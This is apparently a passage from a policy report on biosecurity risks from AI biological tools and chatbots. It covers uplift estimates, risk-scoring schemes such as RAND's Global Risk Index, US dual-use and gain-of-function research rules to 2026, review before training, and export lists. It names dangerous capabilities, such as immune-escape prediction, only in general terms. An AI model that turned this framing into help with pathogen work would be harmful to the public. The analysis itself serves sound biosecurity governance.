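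A rule based on computing power could miss dangerous biological tools, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Many research groups in different countries build such tools, often with modest resources, so a regulator would have trouble finding them all.

The less skill a model requires of its users, the more people it can help. Righetti estimated that the world has about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology and enough money to make an attempt, compared with 20 million who have a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject and 200 million others. In the AI scenario, the share who could make a known virus rises by 20 percentage points among the PhDs, or 30,000 people, and by 10 points among the bachelor's graduates, or 2 million people. Righetti assumed that a PhD biologist is normally about ten times as likely to try, but the graduates would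 still account for nearly seven times as many additional capable attackers as the PhDs.

This calculation assumes that a model can make up for missing experience, but researchers disagree about whether it can. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the uplift measured so far mainly affects computer work, while physical laboratory work remains a substantial barrier.

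Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. Established experts are more likely to gain speed than new abilities. A state programme may gain little beyond what it can already do, but even a small improvement could matter more because it has specialists and advanced equipment. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

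The risk depends on attackers' persistence as well as their skill. Righetti estimated that of the attackers willing to work for one month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A model that was useful only to people willing to work for a year would therefore help few of these attackers.

### Open or restricted access

Access affects risk mainly by changing how many actors can use a model. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it controls, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Google DeepMind, for instance, offers its protein design model AlphaProteo only to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

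Chan and colleagues report that the Global Risk Index, a 2025 assessment by RAND and the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found no correlation between how useful a biological AI tool was for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. Safeguards are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any.

Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), is more concerned about open-source tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access to much of what they produce. Guerra also said AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

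Almost everyone who downloads an open biological model has a legitimate use for it, so 1,000 extra users add far fewer than 1,000 actors to the formula. Many of these tools are also difficult to use without training, but that protection weakens when a chatbot can operate the tool for the user. Zakaria (2026), in the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, considers the risk from this combination fundamentally different from that of the tool alone.

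### Spread and novelty

An agent's ability to spread mostly affects severity, since a contagious virus can reach people far from the original release. Righetti estimated about a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The estimated death toll of such an epidemic is 2.5 million, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

Because toxins cannot spread from person to person, the maximum harm from a model that helps only with toxins is much lower than from one that helps with agents that can. The toxin model could still pose the higher marginal risk if far more people were able to make the toxin, or if they were more likely to succeed. An evaluator who excludes every toxin because it cannot spread ignores both the number of people able to make it and their chance of success.

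Severity also depends on things that no test of a model can measure. Walsh lists vaccines, antibiotics, mask wearing, public policy and the weather. The same virus could do very different amounts of harm in two countries, or in the same country a few years apart.

Novelty can raise or lower the risk. People may have no immunity to a new agent, and it may not appear on any control list. But nobody knows whether an untested design will work, so the chance of success is lower. Chan and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar genetic sequence is not necessarily harmful. A dangerous virus would also need traits such as efficient growth in its host and the ability to spread between people.

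Researchers disagree about whether AI can raise the maximum harm. Sandbrink thought it could, but in 2024 Walsh called this largely unproven and argued that scientists could in principle find the same designs through enough rounds of ordinary laboratory work. On that view, AI makes a given design quicker or easier to reach, so its effect belongs under the chance of success rather than severity.

Later results have weakened Walsh's position without overturning it. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. No published study had yet shown a new AI-designed human pathogen working in the laboratory. Even so, the question greatly affects estimates of risk. When Righetti added the ability to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, whether new or already described,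 expected deaths in the AI scenario rose from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

### Laboratory automation and training data

A model connected to laboratory equipment can do more than give advice. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. They also describe a robotic system whose cell cultures were comparable to those grown by hand. Such systems could eventually make manual skill less important, which would raise the chance of success for people who lack it.

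Automation also raises the risk of accidents, since a machine can repeat an error or continue after a person would have stopped. Both effects depend on the whole system. Chan and colleagues recommend testing an agent together with its tools, and checking whether a person can interrupt it, because the combination can do things that the model alone cannot. The Belfer Center likewise attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own.

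The risk from a biological model depends partly on its training data. Most genetic data is harmless, but a model trained on data that links changes in a virus to their effects can learn which changes matter. If other people can obtain such data, leaving it out of an open model does not remove the risk permanently, because they can train the model on it themselves. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers further trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, which its makers had excluded, and the model gained a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

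### How published schemes combine the factors

Most published schemes avoid estimating marginal risk directly. They grade tools, abilities or data instead, and use the grade to decide what needs attention.

The Global Risk Index grades biological AI tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. Its researchers collected 1,131 tools from the literature, expert suggestions and targeted searches, according to Zakaria's presentation (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107). They shortlisted 367 that might have advanced capabilities and selected 57 for detailed assessment. Each received a score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability.

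RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were Red, meaning high concern, and 15 were Amber, meaning they warranted a closer look case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, much like the model in the immune escape test case. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source.

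The researchers picked the 57 tools from among the most advanced and aimed for a variety of tasks and designs, so these proportions do not describe biological AI tools in general. The Index also leaves out parts of the marginal risk formula. A tool's availability gives some idea of how many people could use it, but not how many would try to cause harm with it or what they could do without it. A Red score is better read as a reason to investigate a tool than as an estimate of its danger.

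RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, which is a serious drawback because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. It is developing an observatory that will assess new tools as they emerge, and a calculator for developers. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and release plans and receive a risk assessment with suggested safeguards. RAND says the result will not certify that a model is safe.

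Another RAND project starts from capabilities. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), published on 8 December, presents an "if-then" framework that identifies hazardous capabilities, sets a risk threshold for each, and links each to policy responses that follow if a tool crosses the threshold. The framework also includes steps that policymakers can take in advance. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way, and that current rules cannot respond to new capabilities in near real time. The approach could save time in an emergency, but only if someone is testing for the right capability when a tool acquires it.

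Chan and colleagues sort abilities into tiers by their usefulness for misuse, their accessibility and the possible consequences. The High tier includes automated laboratory work and several kinds of genetic and protein redesign. General protein design is Moderate, and data analysis is Low. The tiers are a guide for coordinating policy, not a validated score. They can also change with context. For example, protein design becomes more concerning when the user can order synthetic DNA or when an agent does the work by itself.

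*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that covers a model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions in which they would do so. This is closer to the structure of the marginal risk formula because it separates the user and the conditions from the model.

The Biosecurity Data Levels scheme grades biological data on five levels, and its name recalls the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Most data would remain open at the lowest level. Controls would increase with each level, and the strictest would apply to the small amount of data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. The scheme could limit risks from future models, but it is less useful for judging a finished model, especially a chatbot that learned mainly from text.

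### Where the schemes disagree

An open protein design tool could receive quite different grades in the tiers and the Global Risk Index. Protein design on its own is only Moderate in the tiers. But protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category in the Index, according to a hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026). A mature, freely available tool with abilities relevant to misuse could therefore be Red in the Index and Moderate in the tiers. Its tier depends heavily on how an evaluator describes it, since Chan and colleagues put the redesign of hazardous proteins in the High tier, and some tools could do both kinds of work.

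The schemes can also give different results when access to a model is restricted. For example, a model might predict immune escape very well, be trained on sensitive virus data, and be available only to a few approved laboratories. Its limited availability would lower its score in the Global Risk Index. A threshold based only on ability would treat it the same as an open model with equal performance. Biosecurity Data Levels would call for strict control of its training data, regardless of who used the model.

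Each of these answers may be reasonable. An ability threshold helps a developer decide when to begin a closer investigation, before anyone has settled how to release the model. A score that includes availability is more useful for comparing release plans. A single grade misleads when a developer presents it as a complete account of the risk. In the invented example, Model A ranks above Model B on ability alone but below it on marginal risk.

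### The objection that scores hide judgement

Critics of numerical scores can argue that if nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, multiplying a guess at that number by several other guesses produces a score that looks more exact than it is. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is consistent with almost any estimate, so experience does little to show which estimates are wrong.

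Rating risk without numbers still requires judgement. Walsh explains that the data needed to quantify each step is missing, so experts often use "low", "medium" and "high" instead. Two experts may both say "medium" and mean very different things. With numbers, they can at least find the source of a disagreement. For example, Model B adds more risk than Model A only if more than 400 actors use it. If two evaluators rank the models differently, they can see that they may need to discuss the number of actors rather than the models' abilities.

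Righetti published an interactive version of the calculation so that readers could substitute their own assumptions, and asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to review it. The reviewers' median estimates were similar to Righetti's but somewhat lower. In the AI scenario, their estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is some evidence that the results do not reflect only one person's views. But the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

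This defence is weaker for the Global Risk Index, which does not name the 57 tools it assesses. Manlangit and colleagues interpret the omission as a deliberate precaution against misuse, but it also prevents outsiders from rescoring the same tools and comparing the results. RAND plans to publish summaries from its new observatory and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government audiences, so those officials will be the main people outside the project who can check its judgements.

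## Research oversight policies as a source of definitions

Grading biological AI models requires first deciding which abilities are dangerous. Governments have already made a similar decision about laboratory research. Since 2012, US policies building on a 2004 scientific report have described the experiments that need extra review. Some biosecurity researchers argue that evaluators of AI models should start from those descriptions.

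### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that deserved review before anyone carried them out. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee defined the classes by the results of the experiments and did not list pathogens.

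Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The government's first policies on DURC applied this definition only to listed agents and toxins. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for DURC. A project qualified only if it used one of 15 agents and toxins on the list and could be expected to produce one of seven effects. A 2014 policy required universities and other research institutions to check their research by the same criteria. Neither policy covered experiments on unlisted pathogens, however dangerous the results.

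A separate framework followed in 2017 for pathogens that researchers might enhance enough to cause a pandemic. With several sets of rules in force, the Congressional Research Service (2022) suggested that Congress consider whether a single policy with a consistent review process would be more efficient. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports that a federal advisory board on biosecurity called in 2023 for the government to merge the policies and widen their scope. It also reports that many virologists objected that a wider scope would take in too much research whose benefits far outweighed its risks, including vaccine development.

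In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) replaced the earlier policies with one that had two categories. Category 1 was DURC, now with nine outcomes and a much longer list of agents. Category 2 covered work that could give a pathogen enhanced pandemic potential, whatever the starting pathogen, and received the closest oversight. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to review computational models that could directly enable the design of such a pathogen or of a new biological agent or toxin.

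The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the policy. In June, *Implementation Update* (2025), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set out how the agency would end or suspend projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research.

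### What the July 2026 policy covers

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It drops the agent list in favour of a "risk-based approach" and replaces DURC with a new category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which federal agencies may not fund. To count as DGOF research, a project must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

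1. making the harm from a biological agent worse;
2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent;
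7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to far more research. A biological agent is any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. The policy also covers toxins of biological origin. Much ordinary microbiology could produce one of the seven outcomes in such an agent, so the definition has a second condition to separate dangerous projects from the rest.

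That condition is that the research could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The phrase means an event with substantially negative effects on a critical system such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several sectors can count when added together. The effects can also include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. The definition is broader than the AI developers' thresholds, which do not mention animals or crops, but it sets no minimum for deaths, hospital admissions or financial loss.

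Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This standard helps a researcher decide whether a project needs a review. It helps less in deciding whether the project falls under the ban, because the ban depends on a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define.

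### Independent review and the 24-hour duty

A project that could potentially meet both conditions is called potential DGOF research. It can receive federal money only after an independent review to make sure that it would not become DGOF research. The process has five steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal might qualify and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences.
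3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to ensure that no DGOF research takes place.
4. A single review body for the whole government, made up of officials and subject experts, makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
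5. The funding agency makes the decision.

Agencies can request a faster review in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security. The faster review should take no more than 30 days. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' negative answers.

If a project may meet the DGOF definition at any point, even unintentionally, the lead researcher must stop it immediately and notify the institution's designated contact, its review committee and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. The rule covers research projects with biological agents, so an AI developer has no such duty when a model gives an alarming answer.

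### Computational research

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use a model to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". This exception covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The restrictions on DGOF research apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that resulted from computational work. A team in the United States could therefore train a model to predict how a virus might escape immunity, but would need a review before using federal money to build the virus. If the work met the DGOF definition, the team could not use federal money for it at all.

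The new policy is in one respect weaker on AI models than the old one, because it does not repeat the 2024 recommendation that institutions voluntarily review computational models. OSTP will instead convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with the ban on laboratory work. The government had warned in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that AI could create new ways to make harmful pathogens.

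### Which guidance has appeared

NIH's guidance matters more than any other agency's because, according to COGR, an association of research institutions, NIH funded most of the research that the 2024 policy covered. On 28 July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarised the new definitions and repeated two deadlines. Agencies had until 18 October (90 days from 20 July) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to publish guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to set up their committees and name a contact. The timetable is not entirely consistent, because elsewhere the policy gives departments 180 days for their guidance.

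The notice of 28 July did not explain how to apply the definitions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as awaiting agency guidance. It also listed NIH guidance, dated 13 November, on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow screening rules, but that guidance implements a different policy. In August, NIH also published a draft biosafety policy that would replace its existing laboratory guidelines.

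Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 as potential DGOF research remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). An evaluator who borrowed the policy's terms in mid-November would have had no official examples of what they include.

### The argument for borrowing

The case for using research policies to define dangerous AI abilities rests on four claims:

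1. Experts have already identified the dangerous outcomes.
2. Each outcome corresponds to something a model could do.
3. Evaluators can test for those abilities before release.
4. Existing reviewers can judge the results.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue in detail for the first three claims. They think both fields face the problem of keeping a technology's benefits while preventing its worst uses. Biologists have spent years deciding which research creates serious risks, and have also used those judgments to decide what information to publish. Their use in publication decisions is especially relevant to AI, because a model's output is information. Pannu and colleagues do not rely on the fourth claim, but a government that wanted to extend its present system to AI models would need it to be true.

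### Agreement on outcomes, disagreement on severity

Six of the Fink committee's seven classes reappear, in slightly different words, in the policies issued in 2012, 2024 and 2026 under three presidents from two parties. Few definitions in this field have lasted as long. The classes describe outcomes and do not depend on a list of pathogens. Pannu and colleagues consider such a list a poor basis for testing AI models because it cannot include agents that do not yet exist.

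Critics of the 2026 policy object mainly to its vagueness and breadth. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, but he thinks the ways officials could implement this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a news digest for environmental journalists. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

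The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) fears that the broad categories will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invest in facilities and training that make such research safe.

The paused projects show why the wording matters. A study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to drugs could produce the third outcome on the list. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so scientists quoted by 虎嗅网 doubted that work on it posed the kind of danger the policy is meant to prevent. Whether such a study is DGOF research depends almost entirely on what counts as a significant consequence, the least precise part of the definition.

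Officials could reply that no single number would fit a human epidemic, a crop disease and a trade loss, and that expert reviewers can use their judgement. This is a fair defence of the policy for grant decisions, because the same reviewers judge every case and have up to three months to read a full proposal. AI evaluators work separately and under more time pressure, so they are less likely to apply the same wording consistently.

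Evaluators can therefore borrow the list of outcomes more safely than the test of severity. Pannu and colleagues would instead start with abilities that could help cause a human pandemic or a comparable event in animals, plants or the environment. They would leave toxins and pathogens that do not spread until later because the harm they do is self-limiting. This approach is easier to apply than the 2026 definition but narrower, because a toxin that contaminated a food supply could have significant consequences under the policy without spreading from person to person.

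### From outcomes to capabilities

Pannu and colleagues translated the 2024 policy into capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that would make serious harm easier to cause. For each outcome in the policy, they asked what an AI model would have to do to bring it about. For example, one outcome was a change in the hosts that a pathogen can infect, and the matching capability is designing genetic or protein changes that would let an animal pathogen infect people. They describe their examples as illustrations, not a complete list.

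The same method works for most of the 2026 policy, as this comparison shows in general terms:

| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Matching capability in a model |
|---|---|
| Worse harm | Designing changes that make a pathogen more virulent or a toxin more toxic |
| Disrupted immunity | Designing changes that help a pathogen escape existing immunity |
| Resistance or evasion of detection | Designing changes that defeat treatments, or that tests would miss |
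| Greater stability or spread | Predicting or designing traits that affect transmission or survival in the environment |
| Changed hosts or tissues | Designing changes that let a pathogen infect new hosts or tissues |
| More susceptible populations | Designing agents that affect particular groups more than others |
| Recreated agents | Helping with the laboratory work of making a pathogen, or with getting around controls on obtaining it |

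The first row is incomplete. Pannu and colleagues wrote before mirror organisms entered the policy, and their table has no capability for them.

The last row is a looser match because Pannu and colleagues include help with making pandemic pathogens in general, whereas the 2026 outcome covers only agents that are eradicated or extinct. This difference matters for chatbots because Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds are largely about novices who make known weapons, and a novice who grows an existing pathogen without changing it produces none of the seven outcomes. Research policies were written for trained scientists who could already handle the agents, so they focus on work that makes those agents more dangerous. An evaluator who copied the 2026 list unchanged would leave out the main danger that developers test chatbots for.

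According to Pannu and colleagues, producing virus variants that evade immunity was the only capability in the table that was fully developed and scientifically validated as of May 2025. Researchers had explored using computers to design more toxic molecules, and several other capabilities were in development. The list was therefore mainly a forecast, which is useful for planning tests but provides little evidence of what a given model can do.

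The most serious objection to applying research oversight definitions to AI models is that a model can have many purposes, whereas a research project has one. A grant proposal names an agent, a method and a goal, and a reviewer can judge the combination. Walsh and Gronvall point out that the older policies control how people apply a technology, but not how they develop or distribute it. Only a few AI tools produce the kinds of results those policies cover. Far more serve other purposes, such as improving an industrial enzyme, but someone might use them on a pathogen, and nobody may know how well they would work.

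*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. Many biological AI models have a single purpose, which their developers know from the start. Scientists built EVEscape, for example, to predict which mutations would help a virus evade immune responses. A reviewer could assess a plan for such a model much like a plan for an experiment. This approach does not work for large biological models with broad uses, or for chatbots, whose abilities can emerge without anyone planning them.

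Evaluators can still use the list as a checklist for those models, testing for each capability separately, whatever the developer intended. But a checklist does not show how much a capability matters in a tool that almost everyone uses for something else, so evaluators must also estimate the model's marginal risk.

### Testing without making the pathogen

Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities they describe are too general to test directly. Each capability needs a standard test suited to the type of model, a threshold set in advance and an agreed response if the model crosses it. Evo 2's developers adapted an existing computational benchmark, ProteinGym, to check what their model could do with viruses.

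Biologists may not find such results convincing. Between May and July 2024, Walsh and Gronvall interviewed 21 people and analysed 20 of the interviews, all but one with academic virologists. Most interviewees said it would take laboratory data to show that a model could design a new pathogen, and nobody suggested computer results alone would be enough. Many also disliked the question, because a "novel pathogen" could mean a slight variant of a known virus or something with an entirely new function. The sample was small and almost entirely American, and few of the virologists used AI routinely, but their point about evidence does not depend on knowing much about AI.

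Laboratory confirmation would require making the suspected pathogen, which would create the danger that the test is supposed to prevent. The virologists saw significant risks, and little or no benefit, in doing this just to evaluate a tool. Other countries might also mistake the work for a weapons programme. The 2026 policy adds a legal obstacle, since its restrictions apply when someone makes a computer-designed agent. If the test met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, no federal agency could fund it.

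Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by using proxies, such as designing changes to a harmless organism and testing those in the laboratory. Pannu and colleagues want proxies that measure the dangerous ability accurately while keeping the risk of an accident low, but success with a harmless organism may not carry over to a dangerous one. Evaluators can also compare a model's predictions with existing results. Walsh and Gronvall mention tools that predicted, as accurately as some laboratory methods, which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Evaluators can do this without creating anything new, but only for traits and viruses that scientists have already studied. The third claim therefore holds much better for some capabilities than for others, and is weakest for the design of agents unlike any in nature.

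### Who would review the models

The first obstacle to using existing reviewers is that the 2026 policy binds only researchers and institutions that receive federal money for life-science research, and the agencies that fund them. These institutions must check all their life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report any potential DGOF research to their main funding agency each year. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures, although ignoring them could affect their chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require new legislation.

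The binding rules would not apply to an AI company that receives no federal money for life-science research. Many developers of biological models work at universities that do receive it, but their computational work is not prohibited. Most AI models would therefore not be reviewed, either because their developers lack this funding or because no one is handling a biological agent.

The new review body may also lack expertise in AI. The policy lists the fields it must cover, among them microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. AI is not on the list, though the body can add other relevant fields. When Walsh and Gronvall began asking virologists about methods for evaluating AI, most were so unfamiliar with them that the two had to narrow their questions. Biologists have probably learned more about AI since 2024, but a panel of pathogen specialists may still not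 know enough to judge a model.

The review would also be slow by the standards of AI companies. The 90 days allowed for a recommendation are five times the 18 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. A developer could start the process earlier, but the model might change in the meantime.

An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) doubted that biology needs another layer of review, arguing that existing safeguards already support safe science. The expert asked what gap a new committee would fill and who would choose its members. The gap is clearer for AI models. Hanke and colleagues report that no legally binding requirements or standard frameworks exist for reducing the misuse of biological models.

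Research reviewers have some advantages over AI evaluators. They are used to weighing benefits as well as risks, and the new body must let intelligence and law enforcement agencies share what they know. The reviewers could help decide how serious a capability is, even if someone else has to measure it.

### A review before training

Hanke and colleagues conclude that laboratory frameworks are "inappropriate" for overseeing biological AI models, because both the risks and the ways to reduce them are different. A laboratory can stop an experiment or destroy a sample, but a developer cannot recall published weights. Leaving dangerous data out of a model also has to happen before training. Hanke and colleagues therefore want a review before the model exists, perhaps when the developer applies for funding. It has five parts:

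1. **Trigger:** the developer checks whether the model needs a review. It does if people can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if its training data falls above the lowest of the Biosecurity Data Levels.
2. **Risk review:** reviewers consider how many such capabilities the model is likely to have, how severe they are and how many pathogens they would apply to. They also look at the data, the planned safeguards and how openly the developer intends to release the model.
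3. **Benefit review:** reviewers ask what the model would do for public health and how soon, and whether a less dangerous approach could achieve something similar.
4. **Integration:** reviewers combine the two assessments into one.
5. **Mitigation:** reviewers recommend measures in proportion to the risk, such as removing data or limiting access. As a last resort, they can advise against building the model.

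A developer could also make commitments that depend on later tests, such as restricting access if the finished model makes good predictions about viruses that were absent from its training data. Pre-release evaluators would then know which abilities to look for and what should happen if the model has them. Without such a commitment, the developer has to decide how to respond once the model is finished, when the pressure to publish is strongest.

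This proposal criticizes the research policies but keeps parts of them. Its first trigger draws on the capabilities in Pannu and colleagues' table, and the phrase "reasonably anticipated" comes from the 2024 policy. Hanke and colleagues reject the procedures designed for laboratories. Four of the five researchers also worked on the earlier paper by Pannu and colleagues, so their support for its list of capabilities is not independent confirmation.

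The proposal also inherits the problem of judging results in advance. Walsh and Gronvall found that virologists doubted anyone could anticipate what a "black box" model would do, whereas predicting the result of an experiment at least has a scientific basis. Hanke and colleagues accept that even experts apply the phrase differently, and that the problem is worse for a model that does not yet exist. They recommend worked examples, at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymous registry of past decisions. The trigger based on data requires less judgement, since a developer knows what it plans to train on.

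Incentives could be a harder problem, because a university researcher who flags a model may lose time and funding, and a company's own board may put its commercial interests first. Few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to review these models. A slow or inconsistent process could also drive developers to countries with less oversight. Hanke and colleagues would begin with voluntary reviews. They would make reviews compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm, but only if the voluntary ones prove useful and practical. They have not yet produced a scoring system or tried the process on a real model.

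So far, governments have done little of this. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder, named AI in a 2025 statement on research that people might misuse. It encourages researchers to seek independent advice but mostly relies on them to govern themselves. The new US policy appeared seven weeks after Hanke and colleagues published their proposal and does not include review of models before training.

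### Applying the definitions to the five test cases

The table applies the 2026 policy and the two proposals for AI models to the five test cases. As before, the answers are interpretations of the published wording.

| Test case | 2026 policy | Pannu and colleagues | Hanke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | No | No | No, because a chatbot is not a biological AI model |
| Routine procedure | Only the laboratory work, if it could produce one of the outcomes with significant consequences | If it is part of making a pandemic pathogen | No, for the same reason |
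| Immune escape | Not the prediction, but making the virus could count | Yes | Yes, before training |
| Toxin | If someone makes the toxin more harmful and the consequences could be significant | If the model designs a toxic molecule, but with low priority | Possibly, if a biological AI model does the work |
| Laboratory error | Only if the error may produce one of the outcomes with significant consequences | Not as a separate capability | No |

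The immune escape case shows the value and limits of these policies. The 2012 policy would not have covered work on the virus, because the virus was not on its list. The 2026 policy covers anyone who makes the altered virus, but it leaves a monitoring group to deal with the model that predicted the changes. Pannu and colleagues would test the finished model for the ability to predict such changes, while Hanke and colleagues would review the plan to build it. If the virus could cause a human pandemic, Pannu and colleagues would make the test one of their highest priorities.

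The policy's routine procedure assesses the project, regardless of where the advice came from. A novice in a federally funded laboratory would have a supervisor, a committee and a duty to report, while someone working alone at home would have none of these.

The policy counts toxins as biological agents, so modifying a toxin to make it more harmful could be DGOF research. Producing a known toxin in its usual form would not be, even though a model that helped with this might cross a developer's threshold.

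The policy's wording is easiest to misread in the case of the laboratory error. The policy covers accidental results, since research can count as DGOF if it "achieves" an outcome that nobody sought. If the AI agent's error may have made a pathogen more transmissible, with consequences serious enough to meet the definition, the researcher would have to stop the work and send a notification within 24 hours. If the error only let an unaltered pathogen escape, the DGOF definition would not apply, because nothing would have been enhanced.

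Escapes fall under biosafety rules instead. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes the current requirements for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Institutions must report significant accidents within 30 days and some laboratory exposures immediately. The draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend the rules to unmodified human pathogens and to toxins. It would also require a report on any loss of containment that could put the community at risk. That requirement would apply whether a technician or an AI agent made the error.

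## Control lists and export rules as a source of definitions

US research policy stopped using a list of agents in July 2026, but export and laboratory security rules still list particular pathogens and toxins. These rules place duties on anyone who ships or keeps the listed agents and, in some cases, on anyone who shares information about them. An evaluator looking for an existing definition of dangerous biology could start with these lists.

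### What each list controls

The Australia Group is an informal association of 43 members that coordinate their export controls so that trade does not help anyone build chemical or biological weapons. Its lists have no legal force, so members put them into effect through their own laws, such as the EU's dual-use regulation and the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The United States has separate rules for military items, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and for laboratories that hold dangerous agents.

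| List | What it controls | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Australia Group lists | Exports of certain human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, laboratory equipment and related technology | To keep trade from contributing to chemical and biological weapons |
| EU dual-use regulation | Exports from the EU of goods, software and technology, including the Australia Group's agents | To control items with both civilian and military uses |
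| EAR | Exports from the US of similar items, and information needed to develop, produce or use them | The same |
| ITAR | Exports of military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and related information | To control access to military technology |
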